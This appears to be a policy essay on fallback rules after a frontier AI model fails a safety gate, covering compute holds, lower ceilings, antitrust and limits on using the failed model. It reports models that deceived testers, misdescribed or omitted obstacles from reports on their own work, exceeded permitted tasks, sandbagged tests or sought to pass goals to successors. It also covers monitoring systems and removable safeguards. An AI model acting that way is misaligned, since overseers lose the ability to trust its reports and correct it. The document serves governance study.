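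How much a hold improves safety depends on what developers do with their chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a lab that divides its compute between customer services, research on more capable AI and safety research. In its calibration, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the compute used for capability research, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. If a lab uses half its compute for capability research and moves half of that to safety research during a hold, its progress slows by 29%. But the calibration also has the lab's total compute doubling every six months, so after six months the reduced share is as much compute as the original share was, and the pace is back to where it started.

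During a hold, the lab could also put the chips it had reserved for the larger run into capability research. If this doubled the compute for such research, progress would be 41% faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides compute among capability research, customer services and safety, so compute added to the first comes out of the other two. A hold does not by itself determine where the freed compute goes. Alaga and Schuett consider extra time for safety research one of the main benefits of a pause, especially since researchers can then study a real model with real dangers. To secure that benefit, the fallback rule would have to reserve part of the freed compute for safety work or outside evaluators, and inspectors would have to tell safety work from capability research.

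### How a hold leaks

Better algorithms allow models to become more capable even when the compute ceiling is fixed. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a model trained with C FLOP performs like one trained with C × g^t FLOP at the start of the hold. A hold of t years therefore allows the same capability gain as raising the ceiling by a factor of g^t without better algorithms.

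A full step on the example ladder is a factor of three. The leak equals a full step after time t, when g^t = 3, so t = ln 3 / ln g.

| Yearly gain g | After six months, the held ceiling of 3×10^26 FLOP is worth | Time until the leak equals a full step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2×10^26 | 19 months |
| 3 | 5.2×10^26 | 12 months |
| 6 | 7.3×10^26 | 7 months |
| 60 | 2.3×10^27 | 3 months |

A hold still delays developers in every row, because without it they would have had three times the compute as well as the better algorithms. The last column shows how long it delays the capability that the larger run would have brought. With g at 3, safety researchers get an extra year before they face a model of that strength. With g at 6, they get about seven months, which may be too short to repair a serious fault.

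Estimates of g range from 2 to 60. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 as a conservative figure but cites a later estimate of about 6, and Barnett's upper figure is 60. The estimates of 3 are less independent than they look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes its 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed halves every eight months, which gives a g of 2.83. The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also comes from a 2024 study.

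Nobody observes g directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to estimate it from released models in two ways. One looks for models that match an earlier model's capability with less training compute. The other compares models whose training compute is within a factor of about 1.4 and checks how much better the later ones are. The second method gives yearly gains from 0.1 to 1.6 units on a common capability scale, with a median of about 0.4, and that range is too wide to support a precise date for the end of a hold.

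A hold might also lower g. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from growing compute. Some innovations save far more compute at large scale than at small scale, so their benefit grew as training runs did. The main examples are the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. By extrapolation, these two could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If this is right, a fixed compute ceiling would slow algorithmic progress, and past values of g would overstate the leak.

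A hold would not stop researchers from finding new methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates innovations that help mainly at high compute from those that help at every scale, and concludes that hardware limits cannot prevent the second kind. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop each of a set of past innovations. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. The ceiling in the example is far higher, so it would allow nearly all such experiments.

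AI systems could also raise g. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes algorithmic research as intellectual work that AI may automate relatively early. The freed chips might raise g further. If doubling the compute for algorithm research made it 41% faster, as the square-root relation implies, a leak that would have taken twelve months would take eight and a half. This is only illustrative, because the relation was meant for AI progress as a whole. Still, it seems unwise to plan a hold around the lower estimates of g, especially since many mostly reflect the first large training run and leave out gains from reasoning training and tools.

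A hold could stop about half of recent progress. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from higher spending and 3 from better algorithms, for a total of about 11. A fixed ceiling removes the hardware and spending gains for the largest runs. Those gains make up 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count equally. If the gain from algorithms is 6, their share falls to 42%, and most of the growth continues even if everyone obeys the hold.

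The leak matters most when the hold ends. After a one-year hold with g at 3, the next model has three times the compute of the failed one and algorithms that are three times as efficient. Effective compute therefore rises ninefold, which is two of the ladder's threefold steps at once. Alaga and Schuett call this "discontinuous scaling" and warn that developers could improve their methods on small models during a pause, then apply them all at once when it ends. Allowing new runs at the held ceiling reduces this danger because evaluators see the improvements one model at a time, but only if every new model takes the test that the earlier one failed. A scheme could also lower the ceiling to offset the leak, but that would turn the hold into a gradual step back to lower compute.

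### Whom the hold binds

A hold could apply to every developer or only to the one whose model failed. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, developed at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most detailed proposal for holding several developers at once. It begins with testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers then hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes after an investigation, once the models meet a safety standard.

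A failed gate keeps the compute ceiling at 3×10^26 FLOP but lets developers train models up to that limit, while coordinated pausing stops work on similar models of any size. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the threshold for failure to be very high, so that pauses are rare.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make developers comply:

| Version | Who runs the tests | How other developers find out | Who checks that they pause |
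|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Published results | The public and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor tells them | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator |

The voluntary version is closest to current practice, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. A pausing agreement is a contract with penalties, but a developer could decide that the penalty costs less than the pause. A mutual auditor applies the same tests to everyone, but developers may not want to give one organisation so much power. If they each choose their own auditor, the auditors may disagree about what counts as a failure. A legal requirement is the most enforceable, but it takes time to pass, and the regulator may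 be reluctant to use it against an important industry. Alaga and Schuett recommend the mutual auditor for the near term and a legal requirement eventually.

The best reason to apply the hold to every developer is that the danger is probably not confined to one. If one model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP can guide a novice through making a pathogen, another trained with the same compute may well be able to, even if its developer has not tested for it. A hold on one developer also gives its rivals time to overtake it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Developers who expect to lose their lead may conceal a bad result or dispute it for months, and they have less reason to do so if everyone has to stop.

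It seems unfair to hold a company that took care at its current compute level because another did not. It also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing a gate. If any failure holds all five, each has a 41% chance of being held. A developer that eliminates its own risk of failure still has a 34% chance of being held because of the other four. If a failure holds only the developer responsible, the same effort cuts its chance from 10% to zero. Alaga and Schuett see a benefit in holding all developers, since those who depend on one another's results have a reason to share what they learn about safety. That seems true of techniques that are easy to share, but a developer that takes expensive precautions still loses more than it gains.

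Collective holds are also open to abuse. Alaga and Schuett say that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to slow its competitors, and that a lagging one might welcome a pause to catch up. They also say that a pause in the United States could help Chinese companies, but they consider this worry overblown, partly because they thought in 2023 that those companies had little incentive to build frontier models. That reason is weaker now, because Scher and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, among the near-frontier models of August 2025.

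A collective hold that covers only similar models needs a definition of "similar", and none exists. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but leave the measures and thresholds to later research. Each criterion has problems. Two models with equal training compute may have been trained on different data and have different abilities, while a small model distilled from the failed one may share its faults despite using much less compute. Developers also keep much of the relevant information secret.

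Testing could replace part of the definition of "similar". After a failure, the rule could treat every model trained near the ceiling as similar until it passes the test that the first one failed. A developer with a safe model would then lose a few weeks rather than the whole hold, and would not have to reveal its methods to competitors. Which developers are held could also depend on why the first model failed. If testers had too little time with that model, there is no reason to hold anyone else. If a common training method produces deception, the hold should cover everyone who uses the method, including those whose models have not yet shown deception.

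### When companies agree to a hold themselves

Companies that agree with each other to hold at their current compute level may violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harms. But they condemn some kinds without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is an agreement of this kind, since rivals would promise one another not to build or release new models. A compute ceiling that companies set among themselves would raise the same antitrust concern even before any model failed the gate.

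The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead sees little danger in voluntary pausing, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk. Using a mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each developer contracts only with the auditor, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers commit separately to pause, without discussing it, and let an auditor pass on test results. But Felstead observes that the commitments, notification, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement.

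A company could argue that the pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more generous towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (2026), David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further and argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risk increase output and are lawful. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies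 would have done better to present shared safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence.

There was little official guidance when the question became urgent. The American Action Forum reports that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026 and took comments until 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

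On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim but said that companies need not wait for an exemption. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Business Standard's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made illegal AI deal* (2026)). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* (2026)). This objection is close to the fairness argument against binding everyone. The claims are so far only allegations,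 and public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract would be.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and invited the companies to bring him their concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) reports both remarks and describes a possible model, a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. That statement does not settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a hold involves. An older statute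 on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026).

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department revived these letters on 8 July, but on 5 August withdrew one it had issued in 1987. Even a letter that stands would not rule out private lawsuits for triple damages, or action by state attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement decisions.

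Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required developers to stop after a failed test, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy, and the same would be true of obeying a compute ceiling that Congress enacted to carry out a treaty. Amodei similarly wrote on 30 November that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complies. Several bills in Congress would create powers to suspend dangerous AI systems, but none had become law when Tam reviewed them in November in *United States* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. A hold that applied only near the compute ceiling would largely avoid that objection, since few small companies could afford a run of 3×10^26 FLOP.

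## Stepping back to a lower compute ceiling

A hold makes sense only if models trained with 3×10^26 FLOP are safe enough to keep making, and a failed gate can show that they aren't. If the failed model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a hold lets other developers train models with the same ability, and each one adds another set of weights to guard. A step back to 10^26 FLOP would prevent those training runs.

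The case for stepping back to a lower compute ceiling is strongest when a common training method produces behaviour that nobody can correct. Some failures do not justify it. A badly run test does not show that models of this size are dangerous. If the safeguards were weak but the developer can repair them, a hold with restrictions on use is probably enough, unless someone could steal the weights in the meantime.

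A step back may also become necessary during a hold, because algorithms keep improving and let developers do more under a fixed ceiling. Barnett concludes that governments must lower a compute threshold if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but governments can still reduce compute.

### How far the ceiling must fall to stand still

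As under a hold, better algorithms multiply what a given amount of compute can achieve by a factor of g each year. A ceiling of C when a model fails must therefore fall to C × g^(−t) after t years to prevent new capability.

| Yearly gain g | Ceiling after six months | Ceiling after one year | Time until the ceiling reaches 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1×10^26 | 1.5×10^26 | 8.2 years |
| 3 | 1.7×10^26 | 10^26 | 5.2 years |
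| 6 | 1.2×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 3.2 years |
| 60 | 3.9×10^25 | 5×10^24 | 1.4 years |

With g at 3, the ceiling falls from 3×10^26 to 10^26 FLOP in one year. That is a full step down the example ladder, yet a new model at the lower ceiling would be about as capable as the one that failed. A government that wanted weaker models would have to go down a second step, to 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

The formula depends on an accurate estimate of g. If regulators assume 3 and the true figure is 6, the effective ceiling doubles every year even though they keep lowering the nominal one. If the true figure is 2, they unintentionally tighten the effective ceiling by a third each year. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. To offset a jump of that size, the ceiling would have to drop from 3×10^26 to about 4×10^25 FLOP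 at once, but a schedule based on average progress would take nearly two years to lower it that far.

The ceiling also can't keep falling forever. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and by their figures such a cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in two years. Once the ceiling falls to that level, somebody could exceed it on unmonitored hardware. With g at 3, the ceiling gets there in a little over five years. Inspectors could monitor smaller clusters, but Scher and colleagues point out that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those. So the formula can sustain a halt for a few years, and a longer one would require slowing the research itself.

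### Choosing the lower level

The simplest choice is the ceiling of the last gate that models passed, which is 10^26 FLOP in the example. Everyone knows the number in advance, so nobody has to negotiate it after a failure. But the models that passed used older algorithms. If they passed six months ago and g is 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP now achieves what 1.7×10^26 FLOP would have achieved then. To match the capability of the models that passed, the ceiling should be about 5.8×10^25 FLOP.

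A second method sets the number of steps down according to how severe the failure is. Weak protection against theft might lower the ceiling by one step, and deception that survives every attempt at correction might lower it by two. This matches the response to the danger, but it lets the developer and its government dispute the severity of a failure as well as whether it occurred. The severity categories would have to rest on facts that testers can establish, such as whether the deception persisted after an agreed amount of post-training.

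Regulators could also set the level by measured capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government measure frontier models with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and adjust its limits based on the results. Those limits are the minimum shares of compute that a company must devote to outside customers and to published safety research, but regulators could use the same measurements to set a ceiling on training runs. Inspectors would test models of several sizes, all trained with current methods, and choose the largest size that stayed below the capability limit. They wouldn't need to know g, because the test results would already reflect it.

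Measurement takes time, though, and companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project expects that auditors could detect this, for instance by fine-tuning a model on the tested tasks to see what it can really do. A single index could also miss a narrow danger, such as skill in biology. It is probably best to drop at once to the last passed ceiling, corrected for g, and replace that figure with a measured one when the measurements are ready. The initial drop should not require a vote. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an emergency reduction lapses after thirty days unless both states approve it, and thirty days may be too short to complete the measurements.

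### Nuclear reactors that step down by the clock

American nuclear plants have had a similar default for decades. They carry spare safety equipment so that no single breakdown disables a safety system. When a plant loses that redundancy, the operator must act within a set time to put the plant in a safe condition, according to a 1980 letter from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The requirements for each system are called its "limiting conditions for operation", or LCOs.

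The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model specifications for plants with Westinghouse reactors, gives the operator seven days to repair a broken pump, for example. If the pump is still broken after that, the reactor must be in Mode 3 (hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped) within 6 hours and in Mode 5 (cold shutdown) within 36 hours.

If a second pump breaks while the first is still out of service, the instructions for that system no longer cover the situation, and a general rule, LCO 3.0.3, applies. The rule applies whenever a plant does not meet a condition and the operator either has not carried out the prescribed response or has none to follow. The operator must start acting within 1 hour and bring the reactor to Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 (hot shutdown) within 13 and Mode 5 within 37, all counted from the same starting point.

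The shutdown requires neither proof that the reactor is about to cause harm nor a committee vote. The operator can stop it after completing a repair that permits normal operation. Returning to a higher operating mode is harder. While a condition remains unmet, the operator may not enter a mode to which it applies unless the prescribed response permits unlimited operation there, a risk assessment finds the move acceptable, or a specific exception exists.

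The specifications also set in advance how severe the response to each fault must be. One misaligned control rod requires a reduction to 75% of full power within 2 hours, while the unrepaired pump in the example eventually requires cold shutdown. They also require a limit on the total time an operator can spend moving between different faults without any single deadline forcing a shutdown. A compute ladder would need a similar limit for a developer that repairs one dangerous behaviour as another appears.

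The lowest mode is not always the best place to stop. A notice in the Federal Register (2007) invited comments on changing the required end states for short repairs, provided that the operator assessed and managed the risk. An NRC review of a related proposal describes the aim as maintaining or improving safety while reducing unnecessary burden. That is a good reason to allow evidence-based changes to the lower compute ceiling after the automatic drop.

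But shutting down a reactor reduces the danger from the faulty reactor itself within hours. A lower compute ceiling only prevents new models of the failed model's size and leaves the failed model as capable as before.

### Warships and models above the limit

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed to limit their battleships and other capital ships, including those already built. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and names the existing ships that each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of nearly all their other capital ships, "built or building".

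Each navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships unfit for war, by removing guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other listed equipment. It had eighteen months to finish scrapping them. It could sink a ship, break it up or convert it into a target, but could keep only one target ship at a time. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the United States scrapped thirteen ships under construction and two already launched, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

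Scher and colleagues cite this treaty and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as precedents for limits below what countries already have. This treaty is a weaker precedent for stepping back after a failed gate. The governments negotiated a full list of losses at once, and none had to accept a further cut because of a later test. The treaty does suggest that governments should agree on the lower ceiling before anyone knows whose model will fail.

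The treaty's treatment of unfinished ships is also a useful model for unfinished training runs. Suppose a developer has used 1.5×10^26 FLOP of a planned 3×10^26 when the ceiling drops to 10^26. If the rule covers only new runs, the developer will finish a model trained with three times the permitted compute, and others will rush to start runs whenever a failure looks likely. The rule should therefore stop any run that has already passed the new ceiling and let runs below the ceiling continue only until they reach it.

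Finished models are harder to bring under a lower ceiling. The naval treaty let Britain keep the battlecruiser Hood, at 41,200 tons, although nobody could build another ship of that size. Similarly, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets people keep running AI models trained before the agreement, including between 50 and 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, so banning their use would not be feasible. The draft instead limits further training of any such model to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large modifications.

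The navies accepted a comparable limit on the ships they kept. They could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to each ship, but with a few exceptions they could not change the side armour or main guns. A compute ladder could likewise let developers repair models above the new ceiling but not make them more capable. If the post-training allowance remained a tenth of the ceiling, it would fall to 10^25 FLOP, or a little over two days on 50,000 H100s. Developers could also distil the old models into new ones, unless the teacher's compute counted towards the student's total. In that case, a teacher trained with 3×10^26 FLOP would put any student over the new ceiling.

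A lower compute ceiling is not enough if the model is itself dangerous. Barnett proposes at least monitoring what its developer runs and watching for any attempt to move the weights elsewhere. He warns that copies may have left before the monitoring began, a problem the naval powers did not have with battleships.

### Objections to a step back

Lowering the ceiling for everyone penalizes developers whose models did not fail. They lose more than they would under a hold, because they can no longer repeat runs they have already completed safely. One reply is that a common ceiling is hard to abuse. AI Futures Project notes that a government cannot use a compute-based slowdown to single out a company it dislikes, as it could with a rule based on subjective judgements of risk. A developer whose model passed at 3×10^26 FLOP may even benefit, because it can keep selling that model while newcomers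 cannot train an equal one. The newcomers would then have their own reason to object.

Exceptions to the lower ceiling could help. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body authorise training above the strict limit, under its oversight, for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A ladder could similarly let a developer train at the old ceiling if it uses a method whose models have passed. This seems fair if a particular training method caused the failure, but not if the failure showed that any competent developer could reach a dangerous capability with that much compute.

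Under a lower ceiling, as under a hold, companies could still use most of their hardware to run existing models for customers. AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to this. The naval treaty also salvaged some investment, by letting each country convert up to two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers. Investors will object that a lower ceiling strands the data centres they paid for, and they will be partly right, because the price of AI services would probably fall if every developer switched its chips to providing them at once. Companies could also use the period to prepare for later training, so AI Futures Project would have them agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data.

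A heavier penalty also gives developers more reason to hide a failure. If one developer's failure lowers everyone's ceiling, even its competitors may prefer not to know about it. The best remedy is to rely less on self-reporting. According to Scher and colleagues, the NRC stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The NRC's model specifications generally treat a safety test not performed on time as a failure, though the operator may get at least a day to perform it late if there is good reason to expect a pass. Under a similar rule, a developer could not keep its ceiling by avoiding the test.

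AI Futures Project argues that if a company catches its model trying to give the next model its own goals, slowing down probably helps, but it is more important to withdraw the model until the company has good safeguards. A company that steps back to a lower compute ceiling should therefore also restrict the failed model.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. This interval, called the breakout time, gives other governments a chance to notice and respond. A limit on AI could have the same purpose. Governments would estimate how long a well-resourced rule-breaker would need to get from the permitted models to a dangerous one, and tighten the limits whenever the estimate fell below, say, two years.

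This approach can justify lowering the compute ceiling even when the failed model is harmless by itself. A model that is good at AI research helps anyone who has it build a dangerous model sooner, and a ceiling just below the dangerous level leaves little time to catch someone who cheats.

Breakout time depends heavily on how many chips a state has. Suppose a dangerous model needs 9×10^26 FLOP today. A state that expelled the inspectors and used 50,000 H100s could train it in 210 days, whatever the ceiling had been. With 5,000 hidden chips, the same run would take nearly six years. But if g is 3 and the state can use each improvement, its fastest plan with those 5,000 chips is to wait about twenty months and then train for eleven, about two years and seven months in total. A lower ceiling lengthens these times only indirectly, by leaving the state with weaker models to learn from and less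 experience of large runs.

Governments could therefore keep a higher ceiling if they accepted fewer chips, or keep more chips if they accepted a lower ceiling. Scher and colleagues consider the extreme version, in which governments dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, and estimate that breakout might then take a decade or more. They reject it because they think inspectors can monitor the chips, and because the world would lose the benefits of using them. Their draft allows limits on annual chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

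Breakout time is a better goal than a compute ceiling because it measures whether anyone could intervene in time. But it is a worse trigger, because inspectors can count the operations in a training run, while two governments could easily disagree by years about how close a rival is to a dangerous model. Breakout time therefore seems more useful for setting the size of the steps beforehand than for deciding, after a failure, whether to lower the ceiling.

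## Restricting the use of the failing model

The failed model keeps its capabilities under both a hold and a step back. Its developer still has the weights, may already be selling access to the model, and may be using it to write code for its successor. A fallback rule therefore also has to specify who may use the failed model, and for what, until it passes.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how a developer should restrict a model that proves dangerous after release. It draws on cybersecurity incident response. The options range from cutting off particular users or limiting how often people can query the model, through removing features and forbidding certain uses, to shutting the model down. The paper also advises developers to agree with business customers beforehand that such steps are allowed. A gate needs a similar list, but a test result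 would trigger the restrictions, and they would also have to cover the developer's own use.

### From blocked functions to no use at all

| Restriction | Who can still use the model | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked functions | Everyone, except for the dangerous tasks | A dangerous ability that filters can reliably block |
| Vetted users only | Approved organisations, perhaps with every function | A dangerous ability that defenders or scientists also need |
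| No outside release | The developer's staff | Behaviour the developer can't correct, or an inconclusive test |
| Limits on the developer's own use | Staff, for testing and repair | Behaviour that could spread to the next model |
| No use at all | Nobody | Behaviour that isolation and monitoring can't contain |

OpenAI used the mildest of these restrictions with GPT-6 Astra, though it acted on its own assessment and no gate was involved. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level of its cybersecurity scale. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attack works. At first,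 only a group of testers could use Astra for such work.

Blocking functions also hurts legitimate users. OpenAI tightened the limits again in November for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the new limits hinder some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

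The limits also have to cover other models with the same ability. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Terra, a much cheaper model that OpenAI released in October, also reaches the Critical level and keeps the protections built for Astra. A fallback rule that restricted only the tested model would leave a related model like Terra open to everyone.

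Filters screen requests, but an attacker and a defender may make exactly the same request. Developers can address this by vetting users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has strong filters against cyber misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. This approach depends on choosing the right partners. The White House says that Anthropic gave Mythos access to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company said that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the access without being threatened.

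The failed model in the example can help people make pathogens. Few members of the public need that help, so if filters reliably block it, the public loses little. If testers keep getting past the filters, only vetted laboratories should have the model.

Filters and vetting do little to stop a model from misbehaving with honest users. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less likely to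 give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against staying within bounds.

OpenAI shelved the release on 28 September, shortly after it paused training of its most capable models over an incident with a different model. It reportedly kept the base model for further training. Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to a failed gate, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and no compute ceiling depended on the outcome.

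After an inconclusive test, nobody knows which restriction fits. If the model has not been outside the company, it can stay there while testing continues. A model already on sale is a harder case, and limiting it to vetted users seems a fair compromise until there is better evidence. If the test was inconclusive only because the testers examined the wrong version, existing access could continue during the few weeks a rerun takes, unless the developer caused the mistake.

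Turning a model off altogether makes sense when its developer can't trust the systems that contain it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer that keeps the weights can turn the model back on at any time, and the weights can still be stolen. A failure caused by weak security therefore calls for better security or, at the extreme, deleting the weights.

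### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All these restrictions depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Anthropic's filters, for example, are separate, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without such filters. Refusals trained into the model remain after the download, but a modest amount of further training can remove them.

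If the model has been openly released, the developer can withdraw the licence, but this will stop only people who comply with licences. The developer can't find the copies on private machines or prove that all of them have been deleted. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limited their proposals to models that people reach through the developer's own interface, and considered restrictions on use largely unenforceable for openly released models.

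A fallback rule has to address the publication of weights before the test, because developers cannot recall weights once they are public. The rule could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model trained near the current compute ceiling until that model has passed. Even a pass justifies publishing weights less than it justifies selling access, because a developer can still restrict a model on its own servers if testers later find a danger they had missed.

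### The developer's own use

A model kept from the public can still speed up work on its successor. Withholding it may even help that work, since the chips that would have served customers are free for research. Suppose the failed model in the example deceives its testers, and the developer cancels the release but lets the model write training code, select data and grade the next model's answers. The successor could then become deceptive too, before anyone outside the company has used either model.

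OpenAI's rules treat development separately from release. According to Help Net Security, at the Critical level they require safeguards during development whatever the release plans, and call for development to halt until the company has specified adequate ones. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Before extending the model's internal use, OpenAI tested its behaviour, better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These precautions are sensible and necessary because, according to Infobae, the model leaves obstacles out of its reports on its own work more often than GPT-6 Astra did and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. A researcher who relies on those reports to decide what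 to build next may not notice the omissions.

AI Futures Project proposes letting companies use a model for their own AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give society more time to react. In AI Futures Project's modelling, the rule leads to faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones than a rule that reserves compute for customers and safety research. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

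Auditors would have to decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to exploit. A failed model would still need some exemption for testing, because otherwise nobody could find out what was wrong with it.

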